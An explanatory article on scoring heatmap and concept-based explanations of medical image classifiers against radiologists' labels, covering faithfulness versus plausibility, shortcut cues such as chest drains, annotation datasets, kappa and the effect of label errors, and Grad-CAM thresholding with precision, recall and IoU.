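# Measuring explanations of medical image models against radiologists' labels when the correct explanation is unknown

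## Why the correct explanation is unknown, and what radiologists' labels can stand in for

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan and returns a score for each finding on a fixed list, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Most are neural networks, which developers build by adjusting millions of internal numbers, rather than writing rules, until the scores match the diagnoses attached to a large collection of example scans. A classifier built this way can be accurate even though nobody, including its developers, can say which features of a scan produced a particular score. Developers therefore often supply an explanation with the score, either a coloured map over the scan or a list of the findings that the model supposedly detected. Researchers can't check these explanations against a record of what the model relied on, because none exists, so they usually compare them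 with marks that radiologists made on the same images instead.

### One radiograph, two explanations

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and many radiographs of the condition were taken after the tube went in. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* that 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in the test portion of NIH ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs, also show a drain. A classifier trained on such images can correctly identify pneumothorax from either the air or the tube.

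Some classifiers seem to rely on the drain. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a classifier had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means the model ranks every diseased image above every healthy one. When Pedersen and colleagues tested a newer model, MedCLIP, the gap was much smaller (0.840 against 0.812), so reliance on the drain probably varies from model to model.

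A classifier might give a high pneumothorax score to one such radiograph, with air at the top of the left lung and a drain entering between the ribs lower down. A *heatmap*, or saliency map, assigns every pixel a value for how much it supposedly influenced that score. A common method is Grad-CAM, which Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) applied to a standard network, DenseNet-121, in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* The network shrinks a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels to a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each holding 1,024 numbers, one for the strength of each visual pattern it learned in training. For each pattern, Grad-CAM calculates how much the pneumothorax score would change if that pattern grew slightly stronger. In each cell, it multiplies every pattern's strength by the amount calculated for that pattern, adds up the products and discards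 the total if it is negative. Stretching the grid back over the radiograph produces a soft-edged patch of colour.

A concept-based explanation names features instead of marking regions of the image. A *concept* is a feature with a human name, such as "pleural effusion" or "chest drain", and a *concept detector* is any part or output of a model whose activation people read as the presence of that concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) includes an example made for this problem, a pneumothorax classifier whose training data show a drain in every case of the disease. The work uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct internal activations from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. A second AI model then receives a row of radiographs with an overlay on the patches where one feature is strongest, and assigns that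 feature to a category such as drain or tube, border annotation, normal anatomy or evidence of pneumothorax. For the radiograph with the drain, the explanation might list drain as strong and evidence of pneumothorax as weak.

### Precision and recall

Either kind of explanation can be scored against a radiologist's labels by counting. For example, suppose a radiograph is divided into 100 equal squares. The radiologist outlines the air, which covers 10 of them. The evaluator picks a cut-off for the heatmap, and 20 squares exceed it. Six squares are in both sets.

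| | Radiologist labelled | Radiologist did not label |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation marks** | 6 | 14 |
| **Explanation does not mark** | 4 | 76 |

*Precision* is the share of squares marked by the explanation that the radiologist also labelled, here 6 out of 20, or 30%. *Recall* is the share of squares labelled by the radiologist that the explanation also marks, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The same table works for a concept detector, except that the evaluator counts images instead of squares. If a detector for "chest drain" fires on 50 radiographs and radiologists found a drain in 40 of them, its precision is 80%, however many drains it missed.

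The direction matters because some papers treat the explanation as the reference and score the radiologist against it. This swaps precision and recall, so a reader has to swap them back before comparing results. When the radiologist's labels are the reference, precision divides by what the explanation marks, and recall divides by what the radiologist labelled.

In the table, 14 marked squares count against the explanation. Suppose those squares lie along the drain and the classifier did use the drain. The heatmap's precision is then lower because it correctly showed what the model used.

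### What a label is evidence of

An outline on a radiograph is good evidence of where the disease is, but weaker evidence of what a radiologist would cite in favour of the diagnosis. Radiologists also use the area around a lesion, and sometimes what is missing. For example, the absence of normal lung texture near the edge of the chest is a sign of pneumothorax. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, therefore proposes several levels of reference, from the annotated lesion to the surrounding structures that radiologists consult. Eye-tracking can record which structures these are.

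The correct explanation of a classifier is what it used to make its prediction. Nobody has labelled this, and a radiologist cannot, because she sees the image and not the computation. Her outline is no evidence of what the classifier used.

Engineers can inspect every weight and intermediate value in a network, and for some networks they can trace part of the computation exactly. Chapagai and colleagues point out that in a network like DenseNet-121, the Grad-CAM map, before negative values are removed, adds up to the class score apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map therefore divides the score exactly among the cells of the grid, but this covers only the last step of the computation. Each of the 100 cells already combines information from a wide area of the radiograph, so the division doesn't establish which pixels mattered, and it gives no information about whether the pattern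 in a given cell represents "air" or "tube".

The standard terms for this gap come from research on language. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still uses both terms and adds *utility*, which is whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal. In medical imaging, plausibility has narrowed to how well an explanation agrees with what a human expert would point to, which can be measured. Lago and colleagues define it in much this way and call faithfulness "fidelity".

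Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that labels for faithfulness are impossible to collect, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand that reasoning and not need the explanation. They add that an explanation method has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, an argument that applies strongly to radiology. If a classifier flags a healthy chest for pneumothorax, the radiologist has outlined nothing, so every square the heatmap marks lowers precision, and recall is undefined. Yet something in that image raised the classifier's score, and a doctor would especially like to know what. Human reference labels show what the model should have used, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that scoring explanations against them pushes an evaluation towards plausibility. They advise against using such labels in any test of faithfulness.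 They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation simplifies and therefore loses something.

### Poor agreement has three possible causes

If an evaluator ignores this advice and finds that a heatmap agrees poorly with radiologists' outlines, it does not follow that the model relies on the wrong part of the image. The team that built CheXlocalize, a public set of chest radiographs with radiologists' outlines, showed why with a thought experiment. An oracle knows that, of two perfectly accurate classifiers, one uses the relevant region and the other uses a confounder, in this case the drain. The oracle also knows that, of two explanation methods, one shows whatever the model uses and the other does not. There are four ways to pair a classifier with a method.

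| | Method shows what the model uses | Method does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the air** | Good agreement | Poor agreement: a sound model looks faulty |
| **Model uses the drain** | Poor agreement: the heatmap exposes a real fault | Poor agreement: model and method both fail |

Three of the four combinations give the same bad score, so an evaluator without an oracle cannot tell them apart. Heatmap methods are meant for the lower-left case, in which a working method alerts people to a model that has picked up a confounder. The upper-right case is the harmful one, because a faulty heatmap would lead a hospital to reject a sound model. The CheXlocalize team found that the heatmaps they tested located disease less well than radiologists did, but they could not say whether the models or the heatmap methods were at fault.

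More outlines from radiologists would give a more precise estimate of the agreement score, but would not make the three causes easier to separate. Separating them requires information from another source, such as a test that alters the image and measures how the model's score changes, or a model into which the experimenters have built a known cue.

### Good agreement without the model

The table is also too optimistic in treating a method that fails to show what the model uses as one that will miss the disease. Such a method will often hit the disease anyway, because diseases tend to appear in the same places. The heart is near the middle of almost every frontal chest radiograph, for example, so an explanation can mark an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) without any information from the model.

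Qiu (2026) measured the extent of this in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* by keeping the size of the boxes that a heatmap method produced but fixing their position without regard to the disease. For cardiomegaly, the repositioned boxes succeeded every time at a loose threshold that required only a tenth of the box to fall within the radiologist's. Similarly, in *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), GPT-4 kept choosing the central cells of a grid when asked to locate cardiomegaly, and it scored well on that finding. Readers find a heatmap over the heart reassuring, as Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) observe in *Attention Without Grounding*, but their reassurance is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

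Cardiomegaly might be a special case, so a second experiment by Qiu, covering eight findings, is stronger evidence. Qiu made a map without using the classifier. A separate network, trained without disease labels, compared each patch of a radiograph with the same position in 1,000 other radiographs, and the map marked whatever was unusual. Qiu scored the map against 984 boxes drawn by radiologists, counting a success when the area shared by the map and the box was at least a tenth of their combined area. Averaged over the findings, the map succeeded on 50.4% of boxes. Two methods that do use the classifier, class activation mapping and the closely related Grad-CAM, succeeded on 48.4% and 53.3%. The 50.4% would stay the same if the classifier were broken or replaced with a different one. The result depends on the choice of separate network, since two alternatives reached only 32.3% and 14.1%.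 Still, one success shows that a heatmap can agree with radiologists about as well as a standard explanation while containing no information about the model. Agreement rose further when Qiu multiplied this map by the classifier's own map, and Qiu describes the product as "a localizer, not an explanation of the model".

Developers can also produce the same effect on purpose through training. For *CLARiTy* (2025), a radiologist listed the anatomical regions where each finding can occur, and the developers trained the model to keep its heatmaps within them. The regions are broad, covering 26% of the image on average, so they do not reveal the exact site of a lesion. But if such a model's heatmap falls on the right part of the chest, that is weak evidence of what drove the diagnosis, because the training would have steered it there anyway. Similarly, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a text generator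 trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing ones, with no guarantee that they describe the model.

Agreement with radiologists' labels can also rise with no clear change in faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain tumour classifier so that flipping or cropping an image would change its heatmap in the same way. The highest point of the heatmap then fell inside the radiologists' tumour outline in 36.0% of cases, up from 27.2%. Of three faithfulness tests that removed or restored parts of the image, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. The study is small, with one network and one random seed, and the removal tests are themselves imperfect.

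Researchers still regularly infer one from the other. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) uses Grad-CAM to interpret how a model decides whether an image shows pneumothorax. It finds heat along the pleural margins and at the top of the lungs, where air collects in this condition, and takes this as a sign that the model's attention aligns with expert reasoning. That may be true, but the location of the heat cannot establish it, both for the reasons just given and because a drain for pneumothorax ends in the same space that the air fills. If a classifier used only the drain, a heatmap that showed this perfectly could still earn a fair score against an outline of the air.

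### The case for using the labels anyway

Even coarse labels can expose a model that relies on something irrelevant. *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* uses a generous mask around the brain as its reference. A high concentration of heat outside the mask, for example at the image borders, would suggest an unidentified bias. Heat where the disease cannot appear is more informative than heat in a likely place, because a preference for usual anatomy cannot explain it. It might still be an artefact of the heatmap method, so it justifies further investigation but does not prove that the model is biased.

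Radiologists can also label things other than disease. If they outline the drain as well as the air, an evaluator can check which of the two the heatmap covers, and so test whether the drain explains low precision against the air. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* does the same for concepts by sorting features. The quality of such labels needs to be checked. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images that an automatic labeller had marked as free of drains and found a drain in three of them.

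An explanation also has to be useful to the person reading the image. A radiologist could not use an account of DenseNet-121 in terms of 1,024 unnamed patterns, even if it were perfectly faithful. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and medical students, few of them radiologists, and 88% agreed that it is important for an AI system to explain its diagnosis. Respondents rated a box on the image together with a written report, the form in which colleagues already communicate, above every other format. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* describes a model that produces a separate map for each type of eye lesion, so that an ophthalmologist can go to the highlighted region and confirm or reject that one finding. Agreement with expert labels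 directly measures whether an explanation supports this kind of checking.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that drafts radiology reports and displays heatmaps with its answers, rejects overlap scores, arguing that a model can use the correct region without its heatmap tracing the exact edge of a lesion. This is a fair objection to scoring edges, and it favours looser scores, such as whether the hottest point of the heatmap falls inside the radiologist's outline. But it still assumes that there is a correct region and that an expert knows where it is, so the looser scores also depend on radiologists' labels.

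The alternatives are not a gold standard either. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found on breast MRI that the ranking of heatmap methods depended on the method used to blank out the parts of the image being tested. They also warn that a heatmap may overlap a lesion because of image structure or preprocessing, and that a faithful heatmap may not be useful to a clinician if the model relies on confounders.

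A clinician who confirms that a highlighted finding is present still doesn't know whether it produced the diagnosis. In tests by Chapagai and colleagues, heatmaps for wrong predictions were usually as anatomically plausible as those for correct ones. Wagner and Schlippe report that half of their participants trusted false diagnoses that came with an explanation.

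## Collecting the radiologists' labels and measuring how far they agree

Radiologists have to label the images before anyone can compute precision or recall. The evaluator decides what the radiologists mark, how many of them read each image and what they know beforehand. Any of these decisions can change an explanation's score even if the explanation doesn't change.

### What radiologists mark

The simplest label is an image-level finding, in which the radiologist records that a radiograph shows a pneumothorax but not where it is. This is enough to score a concept detector that gives one answer per image, but not to score a heatmap.

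A box adds the finding's location and is quick to draw, but it nearly always contains some healthy tissue. A circular nodule fills only 79% of the square around it, so a heatmap that covers the nodule exactly has a recall of 79% against the box, and extending the heatmap into the corners would raise its recall. The problem is worse for the thin rim of air in a pneumothorax, because most of the box around it is lung. An outline follows the edge of the disease but takes longer to draw. A radiologist can also click on the point that best represents the finding. Two radiologists may choose nearly the same point even if they would draw the edge differently.

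A graded descriptor records what a lesion looks like. In LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of lung CT scans, radiologists rated nodules on nine characteristics. LNDb's *Data Description*, which documents another collection that uses the same scheme, lists them as subtlety, internal structure, calcification, sphericity, margin, lobulation, spiculation, texture and likelihood of malignancy. Such ratings could serve as reference labels for a "spiculated margin" detector if all readers use the scale the same way. However, The Cancer Imaging Archive, which distributes LIDC-IDRI, warns that the five sites used inconsistent rating systems for spiculation and lobulation in about 100 of the first 399 cases.

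How finely radiologists label an image can matter more than the choice of model. *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes IAIA-BL, a model that classifies the edge of a breast mass by comparing it with stored examples and then estimates whether the mass is malignant. Its explanation maps had a precision of 0.94 against the area of the whole mass, but 0.41 against a radiologist's finer marks of the parts that identify the type of edge. Barnett and colleagues deliberately left out recall because each map needs to find only one informative part of the edge, and recall would penalise it for missing the rest.

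### How many readers, and what they know

*VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020) used two labelling procedures in one dataset. Three radiologists labelled each of 15,000 training radiographs independently and without clinical information. Three radiologists also labelled each of another 3,000 test radiographs, and two radiologists with more experience then reviewed the three sets of marks, discussed the disagreements and decided on a final version. The public files contain each reader's boxes for the training radiographs but only the final version for the test radiographs, so they can't be used to measure how much the test readers disagreed.

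The two procedures may produce quite different labels. Roughly 70% of the radiographs in each part have no finding, but interstitial lung disease appears in 1.0% of the training images, counted by majority vote, and 7.4% of the test images. Aortic enlargement is more common in the training images, at 15.7% compared with 7.3%. A majority vote discards a finding that only one of three readers noticed, whereas a senior reviewer can keep it, or overrule a finding that all three reported. The patients also differ, with a median age of 44 in the training part and 32 in the test part, so the procedure is only one possible cause of these differences.

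A dataset with three readings per image can still reflect the opinions of only a few radiologists. Seventeen radiologists worked on VinDr-CXR, but *Learning from Multiple Expert Annotators for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (2022) reports that the same three read 3,315 of the 3,516 abnormal training scans (94%), so measuring agreement on the abnormal scans mostly measures how far those three agree with each other.

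In LIDC-IDRI, four radiologists first marked each scan alone. Each then saw the others' anonymous marks and could revise their own, but they did not have to agree. Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more, all four marked only 928 that way. An evaluator therefore has to choose how many radiologists must mark a lesion for it to count as a nodule. A detector that found exactly these 2,669 lesions would have a precision of 100% if one radiologist is enough, and 35% if all four must agree.

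In CheXlocalize, a panel of radiologists first decided which findings each radiograph showed. Two radiologists then outlined only those findings, so anything the panel missed has no outline. The two could disagree about where a finding was, but not about whether it was present. Their outlines are probably also more consistent than they would be if they had started without the panel's answer, as the radiologists who labeled VinDr-CXR did.

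### Four reference sets and their gaps

MS-CXR, the last set in the table, comes from *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing* (Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues, 2022). Two radiologists annotated and verified its boxes, each paired with a phrase of radiology text, such as a description of an opacity and its position.

| Set | Images | What radiologists labelled | Main gaps |
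|---|---|---|---|
| **CheXlocalize** | 234 chest radiographs for development, 668 for testing | Outlines of ten findings, including devices | No pneumonia or fractures; one category for all devices |
| **VinDr-CXR** | 18,000 chest radiographs | Boxes for 22 findings; six image-level labels | No devices; no location for pneumonia or tuberculosis |
| **LIDC-IDRI** | 1,018 lung CT scans | Outlines and nine ratings for nodules of 3 mm or more | No outlines or ratings for smaller nodules; no diseases beyond lung lesions |
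| **MS-CXR** | Chest radiographs with 1,153 phrase-and-box pairs | Boxes for eight findings | No images without the finding; no devices |

LIDC-IDRI is old but still in use. For example, *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules* uses its outlines and ratings, which the researchers accessed in July 2026.

In the earlier example of the chest drain, an evaluator using VinDr-CXR or MS-CXR can discover that a heatmap misses the air but not that it covers the tube, because neither dataset has a label for drains. The CheXlocalize radiologists outlined chest tubes, but in the same category as pacemakers, catheters and stents, and they were told to ignore the wires and stickers of heart monitors. If a classifier relied on a sticker, a heatmap that correctly showed this would mark something without a label.

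A heatmap loses precision when it highlights unlabelled features, even if they are signs of disease. In MS-CXR this can happen within a single finding. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) treated each box as a separate case. Of their 452 cases, 176 concerned a finding with two or more boxes on the same radiograph. A heatmap that correctly covered disease in both lungs would lose precision when scored against either box alone.

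A large dataset can also contain very few examples of some findings. According to *Beyond the First Read* (2025), 4,394 of the 15,000 VinDr-CXR training images have at least one box, but only 58 training images and 18 test images show a pneumothorax. With 18 cases, one more hit raises the hit rate by almost six percentage points.

### Labels mined from reports

Expert labels are expensive, so most large collections of radiographs take their labels from the reports that radiologists wrote during normal care. A program searches each report for the names of findings and records each one as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. The 224,316 radiographs of CheXpert and the 377,110 of MIMIC-CXR were labelled this way. Nguyen and colleagues object that such programs introduce many errors and inconsistencies, and that the labels do not show where the findings are. Reports are also incomplete.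 If a report does not mention a drain, the drain may be absent, or the radiologist may have thought it too obvious to mention.

Mined labels may still be about as good as a single radiologist's when the question is only whether a finding is present. Lotfinia and colleagues asked two radiologists whether a named finding was present in each of 200 radiographs. One agreed with the dataset's label on 86% of them and the other on 82%, while the two agreed with each other on 81%. This comparison somewhat overstates the quality of mined labels, because the 100 radiographs with a finding came from MS-CXR, where radiologists had already verified it.

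### Kappa

Percentages like these are hard to interpret because two readers who answered at random would also agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Of the two radiologists above, one answered yes for 50% of the radiographs and the other for 58%. If they had answered at random in these proportions, both would have said yes on 29% of the radiographs (0.50 × 0.58) and no on 21% (0.50 × 0.42), so they would have agreed on 50% by chance. Their observed agreement was 81%, so kappa is (0.81 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.62.

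Kappa also depends on prevalence, the share of images with the finding. The same two radiologists read 100 radiographs that all contained the finding, each with a black rectangle over one corner. They agreed on 85%, more than before, but kappa fell to 0.27. Because both said yes nearly every time, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 80%. A low kappa for a very rare or very common finding is therefore not good evidence that the readers were careless, and comparing kappas between datasets with different prevalence is risky.

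Barnett and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which the kappa between physicians labelling the edges of breast masses was 0.61 to 0.65, 0.58 and 0.48. IAIA-BL reached 0.74 with the radiologist who labelled its data, which they note is higher than the agreement between physicians. But the model learned from that radiologist's labels, so it may have picked up the radiologist's habits as well as the features of the masses. The researchers had also dropped two of the five edge types, which changes the task. Labels from a second radiologist on the same test images would allow a fairer comparison.

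### Disagreement about what a marked region shows

To give concept labels, radiologists must name what they see, and they may disagree even when shown where to look. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues tested this in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (2022) with 36 radiologists and 20 lung CT cases, half of them malignant. A heatmap showed which areas mattered to a cancer classifier. The researchers made it by blocking out small parts of the scan in turn and recording how the classifier's malignancy score changed. The radiologists drew rectangles around the relevant areas and described them in the words they would use in a report.

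Gandomkar and colleagues grouped the resulting 1,009 annotations into 41 areas. The radiologists agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only five areas (12%). This figure seems to count only areas where they were nearly unanimous, because average agreement was between 50% and 72%, depending on whether the case was malignant and whether the classifier had classified it correctly. Agreement was almost perfect for some normal structures, including several blood vessels. The radiologists described a single slice in free text, and they would probably have agreed more if they had been given a fixed list of terms and the full scan. Still, the study suggests that one radiologist's name for a region is a weak reference label for a concept detector.

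Boxes that radiologists have already verified can also fail a second inspection. In their supplement, Lotfinia and colleagues report that two radiologists re-rated 120 MS-CXR boxes, 15 for each finding. Each rater saw the box in red with the name of the finding and rated it "accurate", "partial", "inaccurate" or "cannot tell". "Accurate" meant the box covered the finding's primary location.

| Finding | First rater: accurate | Second rater: accurate | Both |
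|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 |
| Pneumothorax | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Pneumonia | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Pleural effusion | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Consolidation | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Lung opacity | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **58 of 120** | **47 of 120** | **40** |

One rater accepted 48% of the boxes and the other 39%, and only a third were accepted by both. Their kappa across the four ratings was 0.533, so the re-rating is uncertain too. A rejected box may be in the right place but cover only part of the finding. That probably explains many of the rejections for edema, which often affects both lungs and may need several boxes. Still, an evaluator who scores an edema heatmap against a single MS-CXR box is using a reference that these two radiologists would almost always reject. The cardiomegaly boxes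 are the most reliable, but given Qiu's results, agreement with them is weak evidence about the model.

### How label errors lower a perfect detector's score

Suppose a concept detector is perfect, so it fires on every image with the finding and on no others. The finding is present in 5% of images, and the labels contain errors. Their sensitivity is 0.80, so 80% of images with the finding have the label. Their specificity is 0.98, so 98% of images without the finding don't have the label.

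Among 10,000 images, 500 have the finding, and the detector flags exactly those 500. The label is present on 400 of them and missing from the other 100. It is also present by mistake on 190 (2%) of the 9,500 images without the finding.

The detector's measured precision is therefore 400 / 500 = 0.80. There are 590 labelled images in all, so its measured recall is 400 / 590 = 0.68. The detector has made no mistakes, but it appears to give one false alarm in every five detections and to miss about a third of the cases.

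The general formulas use *p* for the true prevalence, *Se* for the labels' sensitivity and *Sp* for their specificity. The detector fires on a share *p* of all images, and a share *p* × *Se* both has the finding and carries the label. A further share (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) carries the label wrongly. Therefore:

measured precision = (*p* × *Se*) / *p* = *Se*

measured recall = (*p* × *Se*) / (*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*))

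Missed labels lower measured precision, and false labels lower measured recall. Only measured recall depends on prevalence here. With the same error rates, recall would be 0.98 for a finding present in half of the images and 0.29 for one present in 1% of them, because false labels can outnumber the true cases of a rare disease even when the rate of false labels is small.

Using more readers can reduce the errors in the labels. If three readers each had these error rates and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.999. The perfect detector would then score about 0.90 for precision and 0.98 for recall. In practice, radiologists tend to miss the same faint lesions, so the improvement would be smaller.

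Label errors can also raise a score. A detector that learned to reproduce the faulty labels exactly would score 1.00 on precision and recall, although its true precision would be 0.68 and its true recall 0.80. This is a particular risk when the same program extracted both the training and test labels from reports.

### What an outline captures badly

Some diseases leave no clear edge on an image. Edema, for example, can spread a faint haze across both lungs, so two radiologists may agree on the diagnosis but draw very different boundaries. For diffuse disease, an image-level label or a grade for each region of the lung may be more reliable than a precise outline.

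An absent pattern can be even harder to outline. The missing lung texture in a pneumothorax has a location, but a radiologist who rules out a pleural effusion because the usual signs of fluid are missing has nothing to mark. A heatmap that highlights the clear lower corners of the lungs might show the right evidence for a negative answer, but there would be no labelled area to compare it with.

Labels can also leave out context that radiologists use. They judge whether a heart is enlarged partly by comparing its width with that of the chest, but the usual label surrounds only the heart. Lotfinia and colleagues tested how much evidence lies outside the MS-CXR boxes by covering each box with a black rectangle. Of the radiographs that each radiologist had answered correctly with nothing covered, one radiologist still answered 62% correctly and the other 87%. For boxes that the first radiologist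 had rated as accurate, that radiologist still answered 38% correctly. These numbers probably overstate the value of the context, because the radiologists were told to make their best judgement from the rest of the image, and every covered radiograph did contain the finding.

### A second group of radiologists as a benchmark

The CheXlocalize team also asked three other radiologists to outline the test radiographs, with the same instructions and list of findings, and scored their outlines against those of the first two radiologists, just as it scored the heatmaps. This *human benchmark* makes a heatmap's score easier to interpret. For example, an intersection over union of 0.5 means that the area marked by both the heatmap and the radiologist is half of the area marked by at least one of them. That score is poor if a second radiologist reaches 0.9, but good if the second radiologist also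 reaches 0.5.

Heatmaps can exceed the benchmark, and in CheXlocalize they overlapped with the reference better than the benchmark radiologists did for two of the ten findings. The benchmark also depends on more than how hard a finding is to outline. The three benchmark radiologists had trained in Vietnam, and countries and hospitals may teach different conventions about where a disease ends. These radiologists also knew which findings were present, whereas the classifier had to predict them, so the team made its main comparison only on radiographs where the classifier had correctly detected the finding.

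Evaluators without a second group of radiologists could use the separate readings in the VinDr-CXR training set, scoring one radiologist's boxes against those of the other two. This would show how much individual readers differ, though mostly for the three radiologists who read nearly all of the abnormal scans. Neither benchmark can reveal an omission that all the readers share. If everyone outlines the heart and nobody outlines the chest wall, their agreement will be high, but a heatmap that marks both will still score lower on precision.

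## Scoring heatmaps against outlined abnormalities

To score a heatmap, an evaluator marks the pixels whose values exceed a threshold and compares them with the pixels inside a radiologist's outline. The score depends on the evaluator's choices, such as the threshold, as well as on the classifier and the heatmap method.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced this method in *Grad-CAM* (2016). They apply it to the network's last convolutional layer, the last stage that still records where in the image each pattern occurs. For pneumothorax, the calculation comes down to two formulas:

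weight of a pattern = the average, over all cells, of how fast the pneumothorax score rises as the pattern grows stronger in that cell

heat in a cell = the sum, over all patterns, of weight × strength in that cell, or 0 if the sum is negative

Suppose a network had only two patterns, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their strengths are 4 and 3 would get a heat of 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. A cell with strengths of 1 and 5 would get −0.5, which Grad-CAM replaces with 0, so the map leaves out any evidence against the finding. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and they found that keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects.

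The grid limits how much detail the map can show. In the DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues used, each of the 100 cells covers 1,024 pixels. Stretching the grid makes the map look smooth but adds no information. Such a map can't follow the edge of a small nodule or the thin rim of air in a pneumothorax, even if the classifier used exactly those pixels.

### From a heatmap to a set of pixels

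The evaluator first stretches the grid to the size of the outlined image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the nearest cells. The evaluator then rescales the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Nearly every map then has a point with a value of 1, even if the classifier gave the finding a very low score, so a bright patch doesn't show that the classifier was confident.

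The evaluator then needs a cut-off. Otsu's method uses only the heatmap and picks the cut-off that splits the pixels into a bright group and a dark group with the greatest variance between them. The evaluator can instead try several cut-offs on a separate set of outlined images and keep the one with the best average score. The CheXlocalize team did both, and the choice did not change how the heatmaps compared with radiologists.

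Other studies fix the cut-off in advance. Selvaraju and colleagues kept every pixel above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch, and Barnett and colleagues kept the highest-valued 5% of pixels. These rules can mark very different areas on the same heatmap, so precision figures from two studies are hard to compare unless both used the same rule.

Some heatmap methods calculate a separate value for every pixel and produce a speckled map, which needs smoothing before a cut-off is useful. The CheXlocalize team chose the amount of smoothing for each of these methods on its development images. A published score therefore measures the heatmap method together with this processing.

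### Precision, recall and IoU on one lesion

A 320 by 320 image has 102,400 pixels. Suppose a radiologist's outline contains 1,000 of them, slightly fewer than one cell of the DenseNet-121 grid covers. After thresholding, a wide heatmap marks 8,000 pixels, 900 of them inside the outline, and a small heatmap marks 500, all inside the outline. For comparison, the table includes a map that marks 8,000 pixels at random and one that marks the whole image.

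| | Wide map | Small map | Random map | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pixels marked** | 8,000 | 500 | 8,000 | 102,400 |
| **Marked pixels inside the outline** | 900 | 500 | about 78 | 1,000 |
| **Precision** | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Recall** | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| **IoU** | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Precision and recall work as they did for squares, with pixels in their place. For intersection over union (IoU), the area that either the wide map or the radiologist marked is 8,000 + 1,000 − 900 = 8,100 pixels, so IoU is 900 / 8,100, or 0.11. The three measures are linked:

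IoU = 1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1)

IoU can therefore never be higher than the lower of precision and recall. The map's size also limits it. A map of 8,000 pixels can reach at most 1,000 / 8,000 = 0.125 on this lesion, even if it covers the lesion completely. The wide map is already close to that maximum, so a stricter cut-off would probably raise its IoU more than a better location would.

The small map has the higher IoU, but it isn't better for every purpose. The wide map covers nearly all of the lesion, so it works almost as well for a radiologist who wants a warning about where to look. The small map would be more useful for checking what the classifier is supposed to have found. But if the disease were in both lungs, a small map might have perfect precision and still leave out one lung entirely.

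A precision figure means little unless the reader also knows how large the outlines are, because a random map's expected precision equals the share of the image that the lesion covers, however many pixels the map marks. Here that share is 0.0098, so the wide map's precision of 0.11 is more than 11 times what chance would give. For an enlarged heart covering 15% of the image, a random map's expected precision would be 0.15, and 0.11 would be worse than chance.

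Evaluators avoid plain accuracy, the share of pixels that the map classifies correctly, because it depends mostly on healthy pixels. The wide map classifies about 93% of pixels correctly, and a blank map about 99%.

### Measures that need no cut-off

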